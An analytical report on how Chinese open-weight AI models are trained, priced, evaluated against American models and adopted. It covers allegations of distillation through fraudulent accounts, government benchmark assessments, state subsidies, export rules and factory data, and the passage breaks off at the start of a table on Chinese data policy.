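Chinese labs also store numbers less precisely. DeepSeek stores the weights of V4's experts in 4 bits each, instead of the usual 8 or 16, and rounds them during the last stages of training so that the model adapts to the rounding errors. This saves memory but doesn't yet speed up calculation, since DeepSeek says current chips multiply 4-bit weights no faster than 8-bit ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also uses 4-bit weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes instead of the 5.6 they would need at 16 bits. Moonshot was more cautious with K2, storing some intermediate results in 8 bits but doing the calculations at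 higher precision, because early tests had suggested that lower precision might make the model worse.

Other gains come from learning more from each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, a method for deciding how much to change each weight. In Moonshot's earlier tests, Muon did much better than the usual method with the same amount of computing. It tended to make training unstable in large models, so Moonshot added a step that shrinks certain weights whenever the attention scores grow too large. K2's training then finished without any sudden jumps in errors. Such jumps can force a lab to repeat part of the training.

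Moonshot also had a language model rewrite good texts in different styles. In one test, an early version of Kimi K2 answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly after training on the original texts ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten rewritten versions once each.

Chinese labs borrow freely from one another. Moonshot based Kimi K2's architecture on DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek adopted the Muon optimizer for V4 after Moonshot showed that it worked in a very large model. This is better evidence for Luong's first loop than the download counts, because one developer's published work improved another's next model, though American labs can read the same reports.

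### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A developer can improve an existing base model substantially with relatively little computing power. One way is reinforcement learning, which Cursor also used for Composer 2. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the model's answers. For Kimi K2, Moonshot built a system that could run more than 10,000 separate programming environments at once and test the model's code in each.

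DeepSeek uses a version called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a value that depends on how it compares with the others:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the answer's reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training shifts the weights towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. The group average replaces the second model, often as large as the first, that older methods used to estimate the expected reward. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. Moonshot chose problems of moderate difficulty for Kimi K2 for much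 the same reason.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, then combined them into one model.

Epoch AI's data suggest that this stage can add about six points to a model's score. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.4 when it came out in April 2025, and the reasoning version released in July scored 145.3, although Epoch AI gives the same estimate of training computing for both. For comparison, GPT-5 scored about three points more than OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3.

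Reasoning models shift some computation from training to use, because they write thousands of extra tokens before answering. DeepSeek reports that the small version of V4, with 13 billion active weights, comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tests if it has more tokens to reason with. When the model is open, other people's chips generate most of those extra tokens.

None of the published savings comes close to a factor of 33. The largest comes from Moonshot, which estimates that the design and training methods of its K3 model turn computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of K2. Together with reinforcement learning and the benefit of coming later, such gains largely explain how a laboratory with few chips can build a strong model. But they don't explain why China should catch up with the United States, because mixture of experts and step-by-step reasoning are now standard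 in leading models everywhere, as Luong notes.

### Distillation among open models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, also saves computing power. A weaker model learns from a stronger model's worked examples and so avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, including step-by-step solutions written by its reasoning model R1. The resulting models had 1.5 to 70 billion weights and were much cheaper to run than R1. DeepSeek built R1 itself on its own V3 model, but one of Luong's tables incorrectly lists it as built on Qwen and Llama, like the smaller models.

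DeepSeek used a more thorough form of distillation to combine the specialists in V4. The student model writes its own answers, and for each token, training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every possible next token. The student therefore learns the probability the teacher assigns to each alternative, as well as the teacher's top choice. DeepSeek could do this because it had the teachers' weights. Customers of closed American models normally receive only the text of the answer, and often just a summary of the reasoning, so they can copy those models only more crudely.

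### The dispute over American models

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to The Decoder, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's models, and China's commerce ministry rejected the charge.

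The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee, which investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, made the strongest claims. They wrote in their November report that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks, which hide where a user is, and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They also blamed American firms for helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on.

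That conclusion is much broader than the allegation about false accounts, and the numbers support only part of it. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2's base model. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total about 1%. Copied answers therefore can't explain a base model's general knowledge of language and the world, or designs such as DeepSeek's compressed attention.

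But they could matter a great deal in the later stages of training. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to turn Qwen models into reasoning models, and Anthropic alleged twenty times as many exchanges. Good examples of a model using software tools over many steps are scarce on the internet and expensive to produce. Moonshot's report describes how the company makes its own, using more than 3,000 real tools, over 20,000 invented ones and simulated users. It says that earlier Kimi models and other specialized in-house models wrote candidate answers for fine-tuning, but it doesn't identify every model involved, so it doesn't show whether other companies' models were used.

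The Decoder sees support for the accusation in Kimi K3's results, which are close to the American frontier in general but far behind it in computer security. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a lab that relied on copying their models' answers would have few good examples to learn from. The argument is plausible for K3 but doesn't hold for Chinese models in general. According to US government testers, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, was closer to the frontier in computer security than overall. K3 may be weak in security simply because Moonshot put less work into it.

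Distillation would also help explain why Chinese models trail American ones closely without passing them. A model trained only on another model's answers will rarely outperform it, and the training can't start until that other model is available. But a lab with fewer chips that reads the same research would also trail by a few months. A clearer test would be whether the gap widens if American companies succeed in blocking the false accounts.

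### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model that led Epoch AI's combined score between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag is the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match it.

Newer estimates are mostly shorter, but they don't all measure the same thing:

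| Source | Models | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Combined score | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open models of any country, January to May 2026 | Combined score | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | About 6 |
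| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 |

Epoch AI's four-month figure, from May 2026, measures the gap between open and closed models, not the gap between Chinese and American ones. Its earlier estimate was three months, so open models as a group had not narrowed the gap.

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CAISI (2026), treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the probability of success is

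p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

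On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their questions. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, so it probably ran the model correctly. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, so it is not disinterested, but its method is more convincing than a developer's choice of tests. Its estimate does depend on giving the five fields equal weight, and DeepSeek would have come out closer to the American models with more weight on mathematics and less on computer security.

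Two months later the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Kimi K3 then led parts of the press to declare the gap closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, the site where visitors vote for the better answer, in a ranking for the visible parts of websites. In the general ranking for text, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Moonshot itself was more modest. It wrote that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" and that users would notice the difference. Of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but better than Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of a blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese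 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Comparisons by release date can also understate the American lead, because companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Labs in both countries have released newer models since these tests.

### Differences between fields

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was almost level with the best American models in mathematics and well behind in other fields. CAISI's results, in per cent, include these:

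| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
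| Computer security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |

The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the models, since all three score above 90%. The two software tests are more informative. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that developers have used for years, DeepSeek's model was seven points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, it was 34 points behind. Chinese developers may have trained with the well-known tests in mind, or their models may be weaker on long and unfamiliar tasks. Either way, published scores are likely to make a Chinese model look closer to the American frontier than it will be in a company's daily work.

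Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier vary most from model to model in computer security. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than what ordinary customers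 can get from them.

In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major security test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The House committees cite an American developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. They conclude that one can no longer assume a safe lead of six months in this field. Their example implies a lead of about five months, which is only slightly shorter.

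## Why the models are cheap and how adoption feeds on itself

In January 2026, Moonshot charged about a quarter as much for Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2, although the two models had the same overall score on a large set of tests. Chinese subsidies probably explain little of the difference. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run it and sell access, and this competition keeps the price close to the cost of computing.

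Publishing the weights also limits what developers get back, because they learn very little from the copies of their models that other companies run. The first loop exists, but it works mainly through published research and investors' money. Chinese developers therefore have reasons to charge more and give away less, and some have begun to change their terms.

### How the price comparison works

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes and which cost several times as much. Artificial Analysis, whose figures Luong uses, combines them into one blended price by assuming three input tokens for every output token:

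Blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

In January 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, while Moonshot listed Kimi K2.5 at $0.60 and $3.

GPT-5.2: (3 × $1.75 + $14) / 4 = $4.81

Kimi K2.5: (3 × $0.60 + $3) / 4 = $1.20

Few customers use exactly three input tokens for each output token. A program that repairs software may read thousands of lines to change ten, while a writing assistant may turn one sentence into a page. But the mix doesn't change the comparison very much:

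| Input tokens per output token | Kimi K2.5 (per million) | GPT-5.2 (per million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | $7.88 | 4.4 |
| 3 | $1.20 | $4.81 | 4.0 |
| 10 | $0.82 | $2.86 | 3.5 |
| 30 | $0.68 | $2.15 | 3.2 |

The number of tokens a model uses for a job matters more. Customers also pay for the tokens that reasoning models generate before they answer. If Kimi used twice as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for the same job, the saving would fall from 75% to 50%.

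Both models scored 47, which probably also overstates Kimi's relative ability, because Chinese models tend to do better on well-known public tests than on unpublished ones. A model that fails more often also takes up more of its user's time. An engineer who earns $72 an hour costs $1.20 a minute, the price of a million Kimi tokens, so a few minutes spent finding a mistake can cancel the saving. This may be why developers on OpenRouter still pay high prices for Claude when the work is difficult.

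American prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model about a year older than GPT-5.2, cost $26.25 per million tokens by the same formula and scored only 31. OpenAI's customers got a better model for less than a fifth of the price, a bigger drop than switching from GPT-5.2 to Kimi would give them. A company that can wait a year for a given level of ability saves a lot of money with either country's models.

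The price gap was still attracting customers later in 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models "at a fraction of the cost". In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee concluded that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted.

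### Efficient designs and competing hosts

Some of the low price comes from the design of the models. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan cited mixture of experts and new forms of attention. These designs can let a host serve each customer with fewer chips and charge less. But American laboratories use mixture of experts too, and they don't publish the size of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price gap comes from better engineering in China.

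Competition between hosts helps keep prices low. If Moonshot had raised the blended price of Kimi K2.5 to $3, an American hosting company such as Fireworks AI could have used the same weights to sell the model for $1.50 and taken Moonshot's customers. The host doesn't have to recover the cost of training, because Moonshot has already paid it. OpenAI has rivals with other models, but nobody can sell GPT-5.2 without its permission, so it can charge enough to help pay for research and still keep customers who prefer that model.

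Cursor's prices support this explanation. Composer 2.5 has a blended price of $1.00 per million tokens, less than Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.5 itself. Cursor is an American company with no obvious way to get Chinese electricity discounts or vouchers. It might sell Composer at a loss to attract people to its editor, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a low price doesn't require help from the Chinese government.

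### Losses and reluctant customers

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are "sustaining heavy losses" while they offer prices that American developers struggle to match. The losses alone don't show that these developers are selling below cost to drive out competitors. A company can earn a little on every token and still lose money overall because it spends more than that on research, staff and the next model. Showing that a developer sells below cost would require knowing what it spends on running the model, which Chinese developers rarely disclose.

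Luong also attributes the low prices to Chinese consumers being less willing to pay for software. This explains prices in China better than prices abroad. A company with poor customers at home and rich ones abroad would normally charge the rich ones more, as drug companies do. That is hard with an open model, because foreign customers can download the weights or switch to another host.

### What the Chinese state contributes

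China's central and local governments support AI in several ways, and Luong treats this support as one of the foundations of the open ecosystem. Some kinds of support affect prices much more than others.

The best-known measure is cheap electricity. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to 50%. These discounts have little effect on total costs, because chips cost far more than the power they use. If an advanced AI chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, and halving that lowers the total by about 3%. Even if a Chinese-made chip needed three times as much power for the same work, the saving would be less than 10%, whereas Kimi was 75% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

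Luong notes that data centres in those three regions were also using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. Cheap power seems to have drawn data centres to places with few customers. The unused capacity might lower prices more than the discount does, since the owner of an idle chip gains from any customer who pays more than the chip's running costs.

Beijing also subsidises what users pay for model access and licences. These vouchers reduce what Chinese customers pay but not the list price, so Kimi's $1.20 price doesn't include them, and a company in San Francisco pays no less. Their main effect is probably to give developers more customers in China.

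State money for the developers themselves probably matters more. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing open-source AI, and the House Homeland Security Committee also points to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, was among the investors who put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). But Meituan and the private equity firm CPE also took part, and Moonshot's earlier backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the former Chinese arm of the American investor Sequoia. Such capital lets a developer survive longer at prices that don't cover its research, though it doesn't make tokens cheaper to produce.

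The Chinese government uses national plans to signal its priorities to officials and companies. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 made wide adoption the main aim of Chinese AI policy, with targets for science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which Luong cites in draft form, calls for "high-value scenarios" in which companies use models and then improve them. This is a fair description of both loops. Support for open software is much older. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux in the early 2000s to replace Microsoft Windows, and the national AI plan of 2017 promoted open-source platforms.

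The House Homeland Security Committee sees a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation shows that people close to the government think about open models this way, but not that Moonshot or DeepSeek sets its prices for that purpose. Competition between hosts would keep prices low even without such a plan.

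### The first loop in one example

Luong's best example of the first loop is Tarsier2-Recap-7b, a model ByteDance published for describing videos. ByteDance avoided the expense of training a general vision model by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that can interpret images and video.

The loop closes only if Alibaba also benefits from what others build. A company that trains a video model needs very large numbers of clips with written descriptions, and people are slow and expensive at writing them. Alibaba could download Tarsier2, have it describe millions of clips and train the next Qwen on the results. That model would be a better starting point for ByteDance and other developers.

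Good evidence supports the first half of this story, but Luong doesn't show that Alibaba used Tarsier2 or anything learned from it. ByteDance, whose Doubao models are among the most widely used in China, is also one of Alibaba's main competitors, so at least at first, Alibaba had helped a rival for free.

A company may stop releasing its models openly if it gets too little in return, as Meta's experience shows. Developers around the world, including DeepSeek, built on Llama, and by late 2025 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next main model closed, partly because Chinese laboratories had used Llama's open design to improve their own models. Alibaba could one day close its models for similar reasons.

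### What a developer learns from other people's copies

Alibaba sees guests' questions to Airbnb's Qwen assistant, Qwen's wrong answers and Airbnb's corrections only if Airbnb shares them. These exchanges could be valuable. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using false accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Airbnb's assistant, at 80,000 a day, produces that many in 200 days. The comparison is imperfect, because Claude's answers are useful to a laboratory with a weaker model, while Airbnb's exchanges would mostly show Alibaba where its own model fails. But laboratories want both kinds of data, and Alibaba gives up the second kind when a customer downloads Qwen instead of paying for access.

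Developers of open models can learn from error reports and discussions, see how often people download each version, and test any derivative that its maker has published. But a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own customer records has good reason to keep the result private. Hugging Face therefore hosts few of the adaptations Alibaba could learn most from. Many of the derivatives there are quantised copies, from which it could learn nothing. Luong writes that Chinese models benefit from "worldwide data contributions" through platforms such as Hugging Face, but doesn't estimate the amount.

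A developer learns far more when people use its own app or paid API than when they use its model through another host. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access directly, so they can see some of the traffic to their models, but none of the traffic that goes to other hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic have closed models and see almost all the traffic to them, although their contracts may stop them from training on a business customer's data. If the loop worked mainly through user data, it would favour ChatGPT, which has far more visitors than DeepSeek.

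### Methods, reputation and money

Research methods spread from one Chinese laboratory to another. Chan reports that Z.ai and others adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs to process long texts, much as DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's training method. The Chinese scholars Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, whom Luong cites, argue that open models let laboratories explore different technical paths and share the cost. A laboratory with few chips gains a lot if it can avoid repeating a rival's failed experiments.

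But this exchange depends on publication, not on adoption. Z.ai could have learned sparse attention from DeepSeek's work even if nobody else had downloaded the model. A Chinese laboratory that published its methods but kept its weights closed could help its rivals nearly as much. The number of Qwen downloads is therefore a poor measure of how fast methods spread. Adoption does sometimes bring new methods back to a model's developer. Cursor, for example, published a technical report on how it turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, and Moonshot's engineers can read it, although Cursor keeps its users and their data.

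Adoption probably helps a developer most by making it famous, and Moonshot is the clearest example. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and in March it became public that Cursor had built a product on the model. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Investors put in more than $2 billion in May, and Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July. Demand for K3 then helped the company seek more funding.

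The order of events fits the loop. Moonshot might have raised the money anyway, since investors were paying high prices for AI companies everywhere, but it would have been harder if nobody outside China had used its models. Luong adds that popular open models have helped Moonshot and MiniMax recruit engineers. This part of the loop works without user data, but it requires chips. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity, so American export controls can slow the loop at the point where popularity should turn into sales.

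### Whether the developers can afford it

Moonshot's revenue was about $25 million a month in June, enough to pay for an occasional large training run. If K3 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would have needed about 14 million hours on Nvidia H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $28 million. Most of the expense must come from experiments, failed runs, salaries and the chips that serve customers.

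Investors expect revenue to grow substantially. In July they were preparing to invest in Moonshot at a valuation of more than $30 billion, about 100 times its annual recurring revenue. The company was already lining up another round at up to $50 billion, "even as open-weight AI loses money" (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*). By September Moonshot had confidentially filed for a share sale in Hong Kong that could raise $3 billion, equal to about ten years of revenue at June's rate.

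Its competitors have had no trouble raising money either. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in January. By September Z.ai had a stock market value of $66 billion, and DeepSeek was worth around $74 billion, according to China Money Network. With valuations like these, a developer can keep publishing its weights for years without making a profit. But a listed company has to publish its losses and explain them to shareholders, who may ask why companies such as Airbnb can use its models for free. If share prices fell sharply, the developers would have to find paying customers quickly, rely more on the state or spend less on new models.

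### Licences and closed models

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that openness is a matter of degree. Developers publish weights under licences that differ in what they let users do. In 2025 Chinese laboratories released more models without restrictions than American laboratories did, and Luong counts this freedom among the Chinese models' main attractions.

Some of those terms are getting stricter. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and concludes that "the monetization phase has begun". Moonshot was also in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in September about a share of the revenue if they host Kimi.

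Such deals suit a very large model. K3 needs 64 or more linked chips, so most customers will rent access from a cloud company, and Moonshot can negotiate with a handful of hosts that have lawyers and reputations to protect. Collecting money for a small Qwen model that runs on a single machine in a factory would be much harder, because Alibaba can't tell it is there. Stricter licences could therefore bring in revenue from the largest models and leave the small ones free, which would do little harm to the second loop. A company that dislikes a new licence can also keep the version it already has.

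Developers can also keep their best models closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, alongside their open ones. A milder option is to delay releasing the weights, so that the developer has no competition from other hosts in the meantime and can charge more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and the weights became public in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

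### Beijing's export rules

The Chinese government might also restrict open models for its own reasons. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the commerce ministry led meetings in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The report cited three unnamed sources, two of whom said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and its ability to exploit software flaws. The limits might have applied only to future models.

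Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and developers would have to withhold the most sensitive frontier models from the public or offer them only within China. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and limit adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

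The draft rules of 16 October were milder than the July reports had suggested. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The strictest provisions concern computer security. EconoTimes reported that the draft would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds flaws in software.

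Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers since it came out. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television, which said that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing evidently doesn't want to end open release, but automatic licensing gives the government a list of what companies plan to publish and a procedure it could later tighten.

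The draft also regulates paid services less strictly than open weights. Foreigners can use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid API without an export licence, even if the model contains restricted technology, but a developer that wants to publish the same model's weights must go through the licensing system. The difference in paperwork may be small, but it favours access that developers can charge for and learn from.

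## Whether factory data gives China a second advantage

A manufacturer can plausibly use data from its own production lines to improve its own AI models. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry, and Luong concludes that its data could give the country a lasting advantage that US chip controls do not address. There is little evidence for such a national advantage. Most of the data stay with the company that collected them, and nobody has shown that they improve the general models that other companies build on. For the data to benefit China in particular, Chinese companies would have to share them with each other and keep them from foreigners. Beijing has been building a market for this purpose, but companies still mostly trade data in private or not at all.

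### The loop in one factory

Luong's example of the second loop is a model that inspects products in a factory. The manufacturer downloads a small open model that can interpret images, such as one with 3 billion weights. Its engineers photograph parts on the production line, label the pictures "good", "scratched" or "cracked", and fine-tune the model on them. The finished model runs on a computer beside the line, so the pictures don't have to leave the building.

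Using the model then produces new data. Suppose the line makes 10,000 parts a day, including 100 defective ones, and the model catches 95 of these but also rejects 99 good parts. An inspector who checks the 194 rejects creates 194 new labelled pictures a day, about half of which show the model's errors. The engineers retrain the model on these pictures, and it rejects fewer good parts. The manufacturer can then use it for harder jobs, such as judging how serious a flaw is, and each new job produces another kind of data.

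But the cycle may slow down. The five defective parts that the model missed leave the factory with the good ones, and the engineers hear about them only if a customer complains. The data are therefore poorest on the errors that cost the most. A better model also makes fewer mistakes to learn from. If false alarms fall from 99 a day to ten, the inspector produces about a tenth as many pictures for correcting them. Luong expects each round to bring richer data, which may be true while a company keeps finding new uses for its model. On a single production line that never changes, most of the improvement probably comes early.

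Fine-tuning takes the factory very little computing power. If it starts with 50,000 pictures of about 1,000 tokens each, it needs 6 × 3 billion parameters × 50 million tokens, or 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. A single H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the American limits, could do that in about four hours at 40% of full speed. Moonshot's training run for Kimi K2 took more than three million times as many operations. Luong is right that restrictions on advanced chips hardly affect this stage.

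### Small models as the link between the loops

Luong bases the argument that small models link the two loops on the Nvidia researchers' June 2025 position paper, *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI*. The paper is about agents, which break a job into many steps, most of them routine. To handle an order, an agent might read an email, find the part number, check the stock and fill in a form. The researchers argue that small models can do most such steps faster and with fewer errors, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Developers would use large models only for the occasional step that needs complicated reasoning.

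The lower end of that range is easy to reproduce. Kimi K2 uses about 11 times as many weights for each token as a 3-billion-weight model, so it needs about 11 times as much computing. In practice, the saving would be smaller if the small model failed more often and someone had to redo its work.

The Nvidia paper is weaker evidence about factories because it is a position paper on language models in software agents, whereas a camera on a production line needs a model that interprets images. Luong's other example is more relevant. In 2024, the Chinese company Megvii and two Chinese universities claimed to have built a small model for images and text that keeps some of the abilities of large ones and runs on consumer graphics chips.

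Foreign manufacturers such as Siemens can fine-tune the same open models on their own data, so the first loop gives Chinese factories few models that foreign competitors can't use. Any Chinese advantage has to come from the data, or from using the models sooner and more widely.

### Evidence from Chinese factories

Luong's main evidence from industry is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras on a 5G network supply pictures for AI inspection. The system reportedly cut the equipment repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Luong took these figures from a news release by Huawei, which sells 5G networks and has an interest in such results. The saving is also modest, about one engineer's annual pay at $72 an hour.

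Even if the figures are accurate, they cover only the first half of the loop, in which AI improves a factory's work. Luong doesn't report that the factory retrained its model on the new data, that the model was open, or that any other company's model improved as a result.

Luong cites a Chinese ministry's February 2025 count of more than 30,000 "smart factories" to show how widely such data might be available. If each saved as much as the one in Guangdong, the total would be about 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) a year. But a factory can be highly automated and connected without training any model on its own data, so the count is weak evidence of how many factories complete the loop.

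Luong gives no matching figure for the United States. The national comparisons from Microsoft and RAND don't cover models that run beside a production line. Luong acknowledges the lack of suitable measures, yet says China's second loop is "compounding most rapidly" in manufacturing and logistics. Without a comparable measure for both countries, that claim is a guess, though a reasonable one given China's manufacturing base.

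### Data for robots

Training robots requires data that the internet mostly doesn't contain, such as how tightly to grip a plastic cup. Robot makers therefore record a robot's camera footage, its movements and whether it succeeded.

Open models save robotics developers part of the work. A team at Shanghai AI Lab built InternVLA-M1, which connects instructions to positions in space and to a robot's movements, by adapting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct instead of first training a language model. This is good evidence that the first loop helps Chinese robotics, but it doesn't show that data from working robots improves Qwen, as the second loop would require.

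The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training data for humanoid robots, AgiBot in December 2024 and Fourier in March 2025. Luong counts these releases as part of the second loop in practice. But American robot makers can download the data as easily as Chinese ones. If AgiBot had kept its data private, the data would have helped AgiBot but none of its Chinese competitors. China as a whole doesn't gain much over the United States in either case.

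The Chinese state also pays for robot data directly. *The People's Republic of Data*, a staff brief on China's data policy that the commission published in August 2026, describes state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere where people train robots. JD, one of China's largest online retailers, has opened an exchange for this kind of data. Start-ups also simulate movements on computers.

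These efforts could well put Chinese robot makers ahead, because recording people's demonstrations is slow and expensive. But the data come from purpose-built centres and simulations, so producing them doesn't require China's factories. The use of simulation is also hard to reconcile with Luong's claim that no amount of synthetic data can replicate what companies learn from real use.

American companies have other sources of data about the physical world. The largest training set in Luong's comparison belongs to Nvidia, which trained one of its Cosmos models on 9,000 trillion tokens, 250 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Luong treats Cosmos as an outlier because it learned from huge amounts of visual data, and video and text tokens aren't directly comparable. Video also can't fully replace data from robots, because it doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping, but it may reduce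 the amount of robot data that a manufacturer has to collect.

### How Beijing treats data as an asset

Chinese policy has treated data as an economic resource for a decade:

| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Five-year plan calls data a "basic strategic resource" |
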